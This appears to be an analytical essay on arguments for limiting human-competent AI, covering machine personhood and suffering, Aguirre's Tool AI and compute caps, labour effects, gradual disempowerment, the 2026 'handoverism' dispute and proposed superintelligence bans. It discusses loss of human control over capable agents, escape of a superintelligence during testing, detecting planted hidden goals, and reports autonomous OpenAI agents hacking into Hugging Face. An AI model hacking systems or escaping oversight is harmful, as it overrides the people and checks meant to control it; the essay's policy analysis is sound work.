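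Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that believing a message came from AI made them feel less heard. Together, these results give a clinic an unpleasant incentive to put a human name on replies written by AI, because that would get the best ratings. A patient who discovered this would lose what she had valued.

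None of this justifies refusing the program to someone who has nobody else. Weizenbaum's supporters have a better argument, which concerns budgets. The patients in state hospitals lacked therapists because nobody had paid for enough of them. Once a cheap program is available, a legislature has even less reason to pay for therapists, and patients who now see a person may be given the program instead. A four-week trial could not detect that. The sensible rule would be to permit the program, tell patients what it is, and protect their access to human therapists.

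That is a limit on use, and most of Weizenbaum's argument leads to limits of this kind. The practical question is therefore which roles the law should reserve for people. The case for reserving sentencing is stronger than the case for reserving therapy, because a prisoner cannot opt out of a sentence the way a patient can stop using a program. The case is arguably even stronger for political decisions.

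### An experiment on someone who does not exist yet

LaChat considered Weizenbaum's doubt about machine judges and reached a different conclusion. He used the ethical theory that a right action is one an ideal observer would approve. This observer knows all the relevant facts, vividly imagines what everyone involved feels, takes no side, and is free of disturbing passions. A machine without emotions might do better than a human judge on everything except imagining what people feel, and LaChat saw no reason in principle why engineers could not add that ability too. But a machine that really shared people's feelings could presumably be hurt, so an engineer who answered Weizenbaum's objection this way would then face LaChat's own objection.

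LaChat had in mind a "personal" AI, one that is aware of itself and can take a meaningful part in conversation. He thought people could recognise one by Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. The test is less convincing now, because language models can pass as human in short typed conversations and few people conclude that they are persons. LaChat expected a machine to need self-awareness before it could talk so well. His moral argument doesn't depend on the test, but without it we need another way to tell when the argument applies.

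The argument starts from codes of medical research, which since the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors have put the duty to do no harm above the duty to do good. They protect the subject even when society would gain from the experiment, and they are strictest about experiments that are not meant to benefit the subject. LaChat concluded that making a person could not count as treatment, because before the experiment there is no person to treat. One could call it therapeutic only by claiming that conscious life of any quality is better than never existing.

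Medical ethics allows more risk when researchers experiment on themselves. A volunteer may also accept risks for the sake of others, and the Nuremberg Code's first requirement is voluntary consent. But a being that does not exist yet cannot volunteer. LaChat compared its position to that of Frankenstein's monster, who complains that his maker should never have formed him. LaChat described this complaint as, in modern terms, a "wrongful birth" suit.

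Parents also create people without asking them. LaChat expected AI researchers to claim a similar freedom, and he gave two reasons why the comparison fails. First, people have learned much over many generations about what harms an unborn child, so a pregnant woman can be told not to smoke, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an artificial person. Second, humanity has to reproduce to survive, whereas artificial persons are a luxury.

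The point about experience is convincing, but the point about necessity is weaker, because no particular couple has to have a child for the species to survive, and nobody thinks that only necessary children are permissible. The argument also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. The artificial person would not have existed if the researchers had done nothing, so it is hard to say that they made it worse off. Most people would still condemn someone who deliberately created a child whose life would be little but pain. That judgement is enough to support LaChat's case when the artificial person's prospects are terrible, but whether it covers a limited yet decent life is much less clear.

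LaChat conceded that making an artificial person might be legitimate if its makers could guarantee all the conditions of a sound birth beforehand. To work out what those conditions might be, he went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its ban on slavery seemed to him to forbid the purpose of robotics. The right to freedom of movement might require arms and legs, and the right to found a family might require some means of reproducing. He compared building a person for a single purpose to engineering a baby without arms so that it could become a great soccer player.

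This concession is of very little use to a frontier developer. Companies want human-competent AI because it would work all day for whoever pays the company. If the system were a person, the company could satisfy LaChat's conditions only by letting it refuse the work and leave, and hardly anyone would invest in that. A developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to make sure its systems are not persons, and an equally strong reason not to examine too closely whether they are.

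LaChat called his own list of rights "somewhat silly". He expected engineers to build AI in layers and thought consciousness might emerge unexpectedly along the way. That seems realistic, but it undermines his concession, because nobody can guarantee a sound birth for a being they do not know they are making.

Wieringa (1986), a computer scientist in Amsterdam, addressed this difficulty in a reply published in *Letters*. He thought that LaChat had passed too quickly over the story of *Frankenstein*, in which the scientist abandons his lonely creature and refuses its request for a companion. Wieringa concluded that anyone who makes a being capable of loneliness must give it company, and he doubted that people were good enough to do so. He also pointed out that no test can prove suffering, even in humans, who can suffer without showing it. He argued that we should not neglect artificial beings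 for failing to prove their pain, just as we do not neglect people for that reason.

### A moratorium on artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Under his proposal, governments could lift the ban early or extend it as scientists learned more.

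He argues that people should never risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might cause one, because they could eventually far outnumber humans, although there could also be none for centuries. Nobody can calculate the risk today, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to anything other than animals. He thinks it is unethical to run such a risk blindly, and wants governments to pay for research that would reduce this ignorance.

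Metzinger also offers a first account of what suffering requires. He names four conditions:

- The system has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own.
- It has states that it wants to end.
- It cannot step back from those states and recognise them as products of its own processing. Metzinger compares this to looking through a window without ever seeing the glass.

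If engineers blocked any one of these conditions, the system could not suffer. A machine might keep track of damage to itself and avoid it, while always registering the damage report as just a report. Metzinger cites Agarwal and Edelman, who think this might be possible but would take extra computing. If this approach worked, governments could replace the ban with a design requirement. But the conditions are philosophical proposals, and nobody knows how to check a large language model for the second or the fourth.

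Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally could answer that machines might have wonderful lives, and that a ban would prevent those too. But they would need to know whether a given design produces a good life or a bad one, and nobody does. Metzinger also warns that if suffering made machines learn faster, companies could have a commercial reason to choose designs that suffer.

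### Whether competence brings consciousness

The main reply to LaChat and Metzinger is that a machine can be competent without feeling anything. In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) says that Metzinger's call for a moratorium commits a category error. Krzanowski describes the "consciousness" that attracts AI engineers as a set of capacities that resemble cognition and would make a system better at human tasks. A machine can monitor its own work, and even report that something has gone wrong, without having any subjective experience.

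Metzinger accepts that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and concludes that a fairly stupid machine might suffer intensely. So his argument is not specifically about human-competent AI, and a limit on capability might not cover the machines that need protection. A company could also respect his ban and still build a system that did most intellectual work, provided the system felt nothing.

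Although an AI system can be competent without being conscious, competent systems may still turn out to be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories connect with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Developers have since given their systems longer memories and more ability to plan and act, usually to make them more useful, and some theories treat such abilities as relevant to consciousness. Asking a system whether it is conscious does not help much, because a model trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

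The effect of the ban therefore depends on what it means to risk consciousness "knowingly". A ban covering only laboratories that set out to build a conscious machine is easy to justify on what is known today. It would sacrifice little useful work, since a program that designs drugs, for example, does not need a sense of self. Extending the ban to every company that trains a large model while admitting that it does not know whether the model feels anything would stop frontier development altogether. That would give up large gains to prevent a harm that may not exist, so it would need better evidence that capable models are close to meeting Metzinger's four conditions. Metzinger admits that the research needed to find this out might itself create the first machine that suffers.

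## The case for tools that help people instead of systems that replace them

Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain roles for people however capable machines became. Other critics would allow AI into almost any kind of work, provided it helps the people who do the work and does not become a general substitute for them. They want companies and governments to keep improving AI but stop aiming for human-competent AI. They mainly favour redirection, with conditions or a ban for the systems they fear most.

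### Whether AGI is a sensible goal

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also implies that it is in a good state. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence or designs a test for it has to decide which abilities are worth having. The paper therefore rejects the idea, often promoted by companies, that AGI is a technical milestone like the first powered flight.

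Proposed definitions differ accordingly. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so unpaid work such as looking after a sick parent doesn't count. AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar suggested testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which defines success as replacing people.

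Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think any definition involves such choices, but they object to a few companies making them for everybody and treating the result as engineering. In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of researchers argued in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, and that the promise of a general system lets researchers put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They wanted researchers to state specific goals, pursue many different ones, and give more people a say in choosing them.

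This is a good reason to choose other goals, but it does not show how to avoid reaching this one. A company could automate most office work while philosophers still disagreed about whether its system was intelligent. Preventing that would require a limit that regulators could apply.

### Where Aguirre draws the line

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has made the most detailed attempt to draw a line between tools that help people and systems that replace them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out many steps without supervision. A general system handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for. An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous,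 OpenAI's GPT-4 was general, and AlphaFold is intelligent in this sense. Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three to a high degree, and that a machine which did so could replace people wholesale.

Aguirre thinks a system that lacks one of these properties is easier to manage. A brilliant adviser that cannot act needs a person to carry out its advice. A brilliant trading program can trade by itself but can do nothing else. A general assistant that acts by itself but is not very capable will probably make mistakes that people can catch. Aguirre expects people to lose control of systems that combine all three properties. He also expects competition between companies, and the systems' ability to design better versions of themselves, to lead from such systems to superintelligence.

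To show why control would fail, he imagines a chief executive whose whole staff works at 100 times her speed. They would do nearly five months of work in one of her working days. She could still give orders but could hardly supervise how anyone carried them out. He says controlling a superintelligence would be harder still, and compares it to a fern trying to run General Motors.

The example is convincing about supervision, and it supports Wiener's warning about speed. It is less convincing about preparation, because an executive who had chosen loyal and competent staff might do well even if she could not follow their work. Aguirre answers that nobody can yet examine an AI system from the outside and determine its goals, so its makers cannot choose it the way she would choose her staff.

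He draws the line at "full" AGI, meaning a system that does essentially all intellectual work at the level of top experts without help, rather than exactly at human competence. He thought that AI able to compete with ordinary people already existed in 2025, and he would keep it. Under his scheme, a company could, after safety checks, sell a human-competent system that only answered questions, but it would face the strictest rules if the system could run a business by itself.

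### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre's first measure would cap the computing used to train a system at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the computing used to run one at 10^20 operations per second. The training cap is 50 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and as of March 2025 no existing system had exceeded it. The second cap limits how fast a system can work. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed roughly 10^20 operations per second to solve a set of visual puzzles as fast as a person does. Under the cap, a system as inefficient as o3 could keep pace with people on such puzzles but could not solve them 100 times faster.

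The training cap has a sensible rule to prevent evasion, which is that if a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's computing counts towards the small model's total. But researchers also find ways to get the same performance with less computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a language model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about a hundredth as many in five years, or 10^25, which is half of what GPT-4 took. An international agency would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and Aguirre accepts that the cap may eventually stop being useful.

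Aguirre also doubts that any cap people would tolerate is low enough to prevent AGI, as distinct from superintelligence. To prevent AGI, he relies first on liability. If an AI agent managing a hospital's supplies cancelled an order and patients died, ordinary rules would usually require the families to prove that somebody was careless, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the agent did it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether or not it was careless, as companies that handle explosives do. Aguirre would also make every company responsible for the system liable for the harm, and leave them to divide the bill among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

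A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably under control. This would make tools cheaper to sell than autonomous general systems, without officials deciding what each company may invent. But damages can't deter a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for only 1% of it. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong instrument for harm on that scale, so he adds licences that become stricter as the three properties combine. Several of these licences require a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

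| The system is strong in | Examples | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | GPT-4, self-driving cars | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| Two properties | MuZero, a program that masters several games | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None in early 2025 | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off switch that nobody can remove |
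| Any, if it exceeds a computing cap | None in early 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### What Aguirre would build instead

Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI". People would stay closely involved in its work and make the important decisions. Where it acted by itself, its developer would have to estimate how likely it was to exceed its limits and justify that estimate. Aircraft makers already work this way. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof. Engineers can prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove that a person can always shut down much larger ones.

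He would also connect several limited components with ordinary software, so that people could read what passed between them. Only the combined system would be both general and highly capable. This makes the plan more practical, because people would not be restricted to narrow programs like AlphaFold, but it also makes the plan depend heavily on control. If somebody let the combined system act freely, it would be much like what he wants to prohibit.

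Aguirre concedes that people would wait longer for cures and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but could not reverse a catastrophe. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but offers little to a patient who will die in the meantime. He also expects good tools to put many people out of work, and thinks governments will probably need to provide a basic income or a basic share of assets. He says only "maybe" when asked whether such powerful tools would be manageable.

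### Bargaining power

Even if tools also eliminate jobs, workers may have reason to prefer them to systems that replace people. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, gave the best-known argument for this in *The Turing Trap* (2022). When a machine substitutes for workers, they lose bargaining power because their employer no longer needs them. When it complements them, they become more valuable and can insist on a share of what the machine adds.

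Suppose an accountant writes two reports a day, which her firm sells for $200 each. A drafting tool that costs $50 a day lets her finish five, but clients pay only for reports that a qualified person has checked. If she left and the firm could not replace her, it would lose $950 a day, compared with $400 before the tool, so she is in a good position to ask for a raise. Now suppose a new system writes and checks five reports by itself for $100 a day, and clients accept them. The firm would keep her only if she and her tool together cost no more than $100 a day, which leaves at most $50 for her. The firm produces five reports a day in either case, so no one could tell from its output what had happened to her.

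Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose their economic power also lose much of the political influence they would need to change course. He thinks researchers, managers and politicians all lean too far towards replacing people. Since Turing, researchers have treated imitating people as the test of success. American law taxes wages more heavily than capital, so a firm can profit from replacing a worker even when the machine is no better.

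He also thinks that replacing people creates less value in the long run than helping them. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery, tunics and leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. The example is a little less convincing for AI that can do research, since a machine able to replace scientists could presumably invent antibiotics too. It applies better to firms that use AI only to make existing products with fewer people.

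Complements do not always help workers either. If the accountant's clients want only 100 reports a day, the firm needs 50 accountants without the tool and 20 with it. The other 30 will compete for the remaining jobs and pull wages down. Accountants as a group gain only if cheaper reports attract many more clients, or if qualified people are scarce.

A tool that helps workers can also come to replace them. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as firms automate more of each job, then collapse once firms have automated too much. In the example, the accountant's pay depended on checking, the last task the machine could not do. Workers could therefore earn more as a tool improved until shortly before it replaced them, and might see no reason to object until they had lost the power to do so.

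American payroll records provide some evidence that these two uses of AI affect employment differently. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. In August 2026 the same economists reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

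Other explanations are possible. American interest rates began to rise sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring beginners. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors addressed some of these explanations in 2025 by comparing workers within the same firms, and found that neither computing jobs nor remote work explained the whole pattern. Even so, a firm that needs to save money may cut junior analysts before senior ones for reasons that have little to do with AI. The evidence is consistent with Brynjolfsson's theory but doesn't establish it, and it shows no general loss of jobs so far.

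The gap between young and old also reveals a problem with the case for tools. An experienced programmer with an AI assistant may no longer need the junior colleague who used to write the simple parts. The same product then helps one programmer and replaces the other, so a regulator could not classify it as a tool or a replacement by examining only the software.

### Losing influence without a takeover

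Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument about bargaining power from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over more of these roles, people could gradually lose influence without any machine seizing power or anyone planning it.

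States that live on oil revenue offer a comparison, because rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes have less reason to listen to them. If people lost influence in one area, they could also lose it faster in others. Companies that earned most of their income from AI would have the money to lobby for laws that favour it, and voters who got their news and advice from AI systems might be slower to resist.

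People would still have the vote even if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners in democracies have full political rights and do quite well out of them. But pensioners also have savings, a history of work, and children who still work, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen to a whole population whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues described a mechanism but did not measure it. If they are right, making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because every owner could have a good reason to delegate one more task.

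### The quarrel over "handoverism"

Kulveit and colleagues worried about an outcome nobody intended. In November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether some developers welcome it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species.

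In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He told her he did not want rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay, so the figure is an impression and may be far off.

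On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted AI to give everyone more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quoted the statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with most of this but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

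Three days later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Proponents say it makes sense in the same way that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer. Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remark that year that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

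Amodei rejected the charge the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he thought, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on automating those tasks, because it would save many lives but might also eliminate jobs or let AI improve faster than people could control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

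Amodei's distinction is sound for any single task, since a car that drives itself does not rule its passenger. It is harder to maintain when AI takes on many tasks together. A minister who relies on AI to collect the evidence, draft the options and predict the results still signs the law, but she may have little left to decide. Building AI raises the same difficulty. The Straits Times notes that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say how much supervision would be enough.

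Williams considers the denial not credible, given Amodei's writing and what other leaders at Anthropic have said. The newsletter thezvi finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, but argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. The evidence about Anthropic's intentions is thin, consisting mainly of anonymous reports, one old slide and remarks mostly about particular tasks. The lack of a plan is better established. Wang and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman both expressed support for human agency, but neither described a product or a rule that would protect it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* adds that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all.

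### Whether tools stay tools

Even a company that wanted to build only tools might not be able to keep them that way. The writer Gwern Branwen made this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems that act by themselves will beat those that wait for people, because they work faster and learn more when they can choose their own experiments.

Requiring a person's approval makes a program much slower. Suppose a program needs 100 steps to finish a job and spends ten seconds on each. By itself it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person takes five minutes to approve each step, the job takes more than eight and a half hours, and by the fiftieth approval that person has probably stopped reading carefully. The first company to remove the approvals can offer a much faster service, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose customers. thezvi quotes an OpenAI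 employee who says, similarly, that organisations of all kinds end up giving more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed.

The change from tool to replacement can come in small steps. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described several levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between options, uses other software, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without human approval. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that the risks grow as people give up more control, and they opposed building systems at the top level. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported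 some 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other systems.

In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face. This supports the warning, but it also suggests that the industry has already gone far beyond Mitchell's proposed limit. Programmers now routinely let AI agents write and run code, usually inside a restricted part of a computer. A rule against this would prohibit one of the most popular uses of AI, so a workable rule would have to depend on what the code can access.

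Competition makes voluntary restraint unstable, but a law that binds every competitor removes much of the pressure. American airlines have to put two pilots in the cockpit, so none of them can undercut the others by flying with one. Aguirre's liability rules would do something similar by making autonomy expensive for everyone. People also don't need to approve every step. If only five of the 100 steps, such as paying money or deleting records, could do serious damage, and a person checked those, the job would take about 42 minutes. That would keep most of the time savings, but somebody would have to know beforehand which five steps to check.

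It is harder to deal with what people do to a system once they have it. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that fed the model's answers back to it so it could pursue a goal over many steps. AutoGPT worked badly, mainly because the model was not good enough. Aguirre admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or that avoid questions about how to act. Many customers would pay more for a model without these handicaps, and anyone with a copy could try to remove them.

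For this reason Aguirre's exemption for passive systems covers only those that would stay passive after modest changes. The best general models of late 2026 would probably fail that test, and companies already sell many of them as agents. A government that adopted his scheme now would have to license or withdraw products that people use every day, or set the threshold high enough to exempt them and accept the risk that some exempt systems are dangerous. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold avoid the problem because nobody can turn them into a general agent with a few lines of code. For general systems, a policy of favoring tools needs a regulator that can inspect models before release and keep the most capable ones from being copied.

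## The case for a ban until safety and public consent are shown

Under Aguirre's scheme, the makers of the most capable systems would need official approval of a safety plan before training. A stricter proposal is to start with a ban and lift it only once there is evidence of safety and the public has agreed. Its supporters argue that the people who want to build the most capable AI should have to show that it would not end in disaster, though they don't claim to have proved that it would.

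### Why the burden might fall on the builders

Other industries already work under such a rule. After an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, thinks AI should be no exception. He said that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

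Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives a philosophical version of the argument, which has four steps:

1. When an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. This is the precautionary principle.
2. Creating AGI could do harm of this kind, up to and including human extinction.
3. Nobody has good evidence that general intelligence is safe in the long run, even for the species that has it.
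4. The people who want to build AGI must therefore show that its risks are manageable. Their opponents don't have to show that the risks are unmanageable.

Klotz says explicitly that the principle does not entail a ban. To reach one, a supporter must add that nobody may go ahead until the builders have met their burden, and that they have not yet met it. The second claim is easy to defend, since several heads of AI companies say publicly that people could lose control of the technology. The first is a policy choice. A government could instead let companies continue under supervision while they collected the evidence, which would be reasonable if any accident along the way were small enough to recover from.

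Klotz supports the third step with evidence from evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long without anything like general intelligence. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago spared animals that were small, ate many kinds of food, or lived in burrows or water, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains run a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz suspects the danger lies in general intelligence itself, because a mind that can change its surroundings profoundly can also change them in ways it does not foresee. If so, even an AGI that shared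 human values would be dangerous.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and the group is 450 million years old, so it would be fairer to compare them with mammals than with one species of mammal. Klotz concedes that people can only observe the lineages that have survived so far. Organisms without intelligence can also wreck their own environment. When cyanobacteria began filling the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, they probably poisoned much of the life around them, and some geologists think they also set off an ice age that was disastrous for the cyanobacteria themselves. The objection Klotz takes most seriously is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He answers that no species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that humans seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them.

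A plausible danger and an irreversible result are enough to support the burden-of-proof argument, even without the horseshoe crabs. The burden also belongs on the builders for more ordinary reasons. They have the models and the test results, they expect to profit, and they would be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it. If outsiders had to prove the danger instead, they would need evidence that only the builders hold.

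Some AI developers now accept part of this case. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before progressing past capability thresholds. They also wanted shared standards, so that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. Their proposal would let development continue until it reached a threshold, whereas a ban would stop it until somebody lifted the ban. The practical difference could be small if the next threshold were close and the people assessing the safeguards were strict.

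### Whether waiting is the safe choice

In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders granted that experts' fears about AI might turn out to be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. This is the everyday version of the precautionary principle, and it assumes that waiting is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction can also do serious and irreversible harm. For example, if a government blocked a system that could have designed vaccines within days, and a new virus then killed 20 million people, the principle would have ruled out blocking the system as well as building it.

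Supporters of a ban can reply that humanity would recover from such a pandemic but not from an existential catastrophe. This reply works as long as waiting risks only recoverable harm. But if AI could also prevent an existential catastrophe, such as an engineered virus that would kill nearly everyone, then building AI and banning it both risk an irreversible loss. People then can't use the principle to choose between them and have to compare probabilities.

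The objection is weaker against Klotz's version, which is about who must supply the evidence. A company that says its system will protect humanity from pandemics is making a safety claim, and it can be asked to support that claim too. It would have to show that narrower systems, which a ban would permit, could not provide the same protection.

### Two conditions for lifting a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted both conditions in a draft bill of March 2026 that would have halted the construction of new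 AI data centres.

The Statement's prohibition is aimed at systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could build a human-competent system without violating it. The two kinds of system might be hard to keep separate in practice, because the company could set thousands of copies of the human-competent system to work on designing its successor.

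The burden-of-proof argument supports the safety condition but not the consent condition. A surgeon who has shown that an operation is safe still needs the patient's permission, because the patient may not want its effects. Similarly, a superintelligence might stay perfectly under control and still leave most people without work or political influence, so they could reasonably refuse it. Public approval would not make it safe either, since the public can be wrong about engineering. But the public, unlike a patient, never agrees unanimously, and those who refused would have to live with the decision anyway. The Statement does not specify how strong the buy-in must be or how to measure it.

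The safety condition is very hard to meet. Researchers can try a drug on a few dozen volunteers before anyone sells it, but a superintelligence that escaped during a trial would put everybody at risk. Scientists would have to infer its safety from tests on weaker systems, which may behave differently. Consensus also forms slowly, even when the evidence is good. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990 but did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021, although it had temperature records throughout.

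A critic could therefore say that the Statement is a permanent ban presented as a temporary one. Its supporters can largely accept this. They can answer that a city keeps a bridge closed until engineers show that it will stand, however difficult the calculation is. That is a good answer if someone can work on the calculation, so AI researchers would need access to capable models during the ban. Naming some of the required evidence beforehand would also help. Scientists might, for example, require a method that reliably finds hidden goals when other researchers plant them in test models. Otherwise developers would not know what to aim for, and opponents could keep asking for more studies.

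### A ban with no conditions

Sanders and Casar went further than the Statement. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

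Neither of the Statement's conditions appears in that summary. The pause would end when a regulator and its rules existed, even if scientists still disagreed about whether the next model was safe. The permanent ban would have no conditions for ending, but as Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Congress could undo it by passing another law. Because Congress would not need to wait for a scientific consensus, the permanent ban would in this respect be easier to lift than the Statement's conditional one.

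The reasons for the two proposals also differ. Sanders wrote that "human beings must retain control of this planet", and Casar feared both AI that acts on its own and superintelligence in the hands of "the wrong humans". A safety test would not address the fear about the wrong humans, because a superintelligence that obeyed one company or one president would pass it. People who mainly fear an accident have reason to prefer the Statement, while those who think nobody should hold that much power have reason to prefer an unconditional ban.

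### Whether the ban covers human-competent AI

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September, and the change affects whether the ban would cover human-competent AI. The summary of 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The Associated Press, which had a copy of the bill, also reported "exceeds" in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

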